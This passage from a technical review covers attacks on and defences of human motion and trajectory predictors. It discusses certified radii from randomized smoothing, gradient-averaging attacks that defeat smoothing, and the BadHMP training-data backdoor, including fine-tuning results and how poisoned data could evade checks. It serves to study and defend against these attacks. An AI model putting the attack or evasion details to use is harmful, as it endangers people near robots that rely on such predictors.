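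$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde f(X+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

Here $q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $R$ equals $\sigma$, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If these are 1.0 and 1.8 m, no perturbation within the radius can push the median outside that range, however well the attacker knows the system. In practice the program estimates the percentiles from a finite sample, so a strict guarantee requires a slightly wider range.

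Bahari and colleagues set $R$ to 0.1 m and used 100 noisy copies. On clean data, the average error of EqMotion's final predicted position, 4.8 seconds ahead, rose only from 1.12 to 1.14 m. But the worst error the certificate allowed averaged 2.07 m. In 57% of cases, at least one neighbouring pedestrian was inside the certified region, while the predicted collision rate was 10.6%. A planner that avoided the whole region would often have to give way unnecessarily.

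Using the median gave considerably narrower limits than using the mean, which also requires a maximum range for the outputs. Filtering each noisy copy before forecasting narrowed the limit around the final position from 1.20 to 0.78 m at the same accuracy. Each smoothed forecast took less than 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough for predicting a pedestrian's motion over several seconds but slow for a robot that receives a pose every 40 milliseconds.

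Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a different statement: that the forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true future. They count how many noisy copies give a safe forecast, calculate a cautious lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the true share, and obtain the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

For stochastic predictors, the certificate can cover either the best of several forecasts or nearly the whole range. Covering the range is more useful for safety because the best forecast can't be identified in advance. On one pedestrian path, smoothed Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m, about the largest that the 1,000 noisy copies could establish. However, the threshold for "safe" in that test was an average error of 2 m, which would be far too loose for a robot arm. The calculation also requires the true future path, so it can be used to evaluate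 a predictor on recorded data but not to certify a live forecast.

A certificate for a skeleton would need a larger radius because a skeleton has more coordinates. If each of the 660 coordinates in a ten-frame record can change by 3.3 mm, the L2 norm of the change can reach $3.3\sqrt{660} \approx 85$ mm. With 10,000 noisy copies, TrajRS can certify a radius of at most about $3.2\sigma$, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 27 mm per coordinate, or 59 mm for a 50-frame record. Some pose predictors tolerate 27 mm of noise, but it would change the length of a 250 mm forearm by about 38 mm from copy to copy.

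Such a certificate would cover every perturbation inside the radius, natural or not, including some that a 3.3 mm cap on each coordinate excludes. For example, one hand drifting smoothly until it is 32 mm out of place has an L2 norm of about 50 mm. But the certificate would not cover the whole body sliding 100 mm to one side, which has a norm of about 1.5 m. The certificate has the same faults as the norm, so an informed attacker would look for natural changes outside the radius. Moving each body to a standard position and orientation first would remove slides and turns, but not changes in timing or large coordinated changes of pose.

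A certificate also doesn't make a predictor robust, even when it correctly measures how fragile the predictor is. For the rule that continues the latest velocity for ten frames, the certified limit on the change in each predicted coordinate is $R\sqrt{11^2+10^2}$, or about 149 mm for a radius $R$ of 10 mm, regardless of the amount of noise.

### Attacks that average over the noise

*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* combines random noise with a filter over time, and reports that recognisers stayed over 60% accurate under attack. Such results depend on how the attack handles the randomness. If it computes its gradient from one noisy copy, part of each step follows the noise. Averaging the gradients from 25 copies cuts the random part to a fifth, but takes 25 times the computation.

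This is why averaging raised SMART's success rate from 43% to 81% in the test by Chang and colleagues. The defence had seemed to protect against SMART mostly because the attack wasn't suited to it. The plain iterative attack succeeded 82% of the time with or without averaging.

The defence did make SMART easier to notice, because averaging greatly increased the variation in bone length and raised foot skating from 0.12 to 0.31. A bone-length check might therefore catch many attacks that get past smoothing, at least on clean recordings. Chang and colleagues did not test this combination. It would probably be less effective against their own diffusion-based attack, which distorts bones much less.

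A smoothed motion predictor needs to be tested against an attacker who averages the gradient of the forecast error over many noisy copies of the input. Reporting only the result for a single copy would overstate the protection.

### Physics inside the predictor

A predictor with built-in physics can rule out forecasts of movements that a human body could not perform. PhysMoP, for example, computes accelerations from estimated forces, but nobody seems to have tested an attack on it.

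Its equations still take their starting pose and velocity from the observed frames. In the forearm example, the attack makes a stationary wrist appear to move sideways at 6.6 mm per frame. Physically correct equations would continue that movement until the estimated forces stopped it. An attacker could also target the networks that estimate the forces.

Building physics into a predictor may make attacks harder to detect. If an attack makes an ordinary network forecast a collapsing skeleton, a simple check on the output can flag it. A physics-based predictor under attack is more likely to forecast a natural movement in the wrong direction.

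Predictors that take joint angles as input also have only limited protection. Duan and colleagues say that their attack doesn't apply directly to such models, but an attacker can perturb the angles instead.

### Removing a backdoor

None of the defences above addresses a backdoor that a predictor learned from poisoned training data. The trigger is a real arm movement, so it can pass checks on the input, and the network responds to it as it was trained to.

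Xu and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data removes their backdoor, BadHMP. They gave the defender 30% of the original clean training sequences and trained the poisoned models on these for another 30 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives the distance in millimetres between the forecast and the attacker's target when the trigger was present.

| Model and dataset | Forecast time | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Model without a backdoor |
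|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, Human3.6M | 400 ms | 4.8 | 20.3 | 121.0 |
| LTD, Human3.6M | 1000 ms | 7.1 | 21.7 | 168.5 |
| HRI, CMU-Mocap | 400 ms | 4.1 | 10.3 | 122.3 |
| HRI, CMU-Mocap | 1000 ms | 7.4 | 16.1 | 239.5 |

Fine-tuning closed only 13% of the gap to a normal model for LTD at 400 milliseconds, and 5% for HRI. This is probably because clean data rarely contains anything like the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to change the network's response to it. Training a new network on only the trusted 30% of the data would avoid the backdoor, probably with some loss of accuracy.

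Finding the poisoned sequences before training would be better, but Xu and colleagues show that simple limits on acceleration or jerk would miss them. On Human3.6M, the largest acceleration was 43.7 in poisoned sequences and 44.1 in clean ones, and the largest jerk was 75.7 in poisoned sequences and 72.7 in clean ones. However, these maxima come from the most vigorous sequences and could hide abrupt changes in gentler ones. The poisoning method replaces the future movement of every joint from frame 51 onwards, so a foot that was moving at 1 m/s can stop completely between two frames.

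The poisoned futures are also suspiciously similar. Xu and colleagues made all the poisoned sequences in an experiment from one source recording. Because Human3.6M uses a skeleton of fixed size, every joint then makes the same movement after frame 50 in every poisoned sequence. A search for repeated future movements should easily find such a group when it makes up 10% of the data, though nobody seems to have tried it. An informed attacker could use several source recordings, but the network would then have to learn a less consistent response to the trigger.
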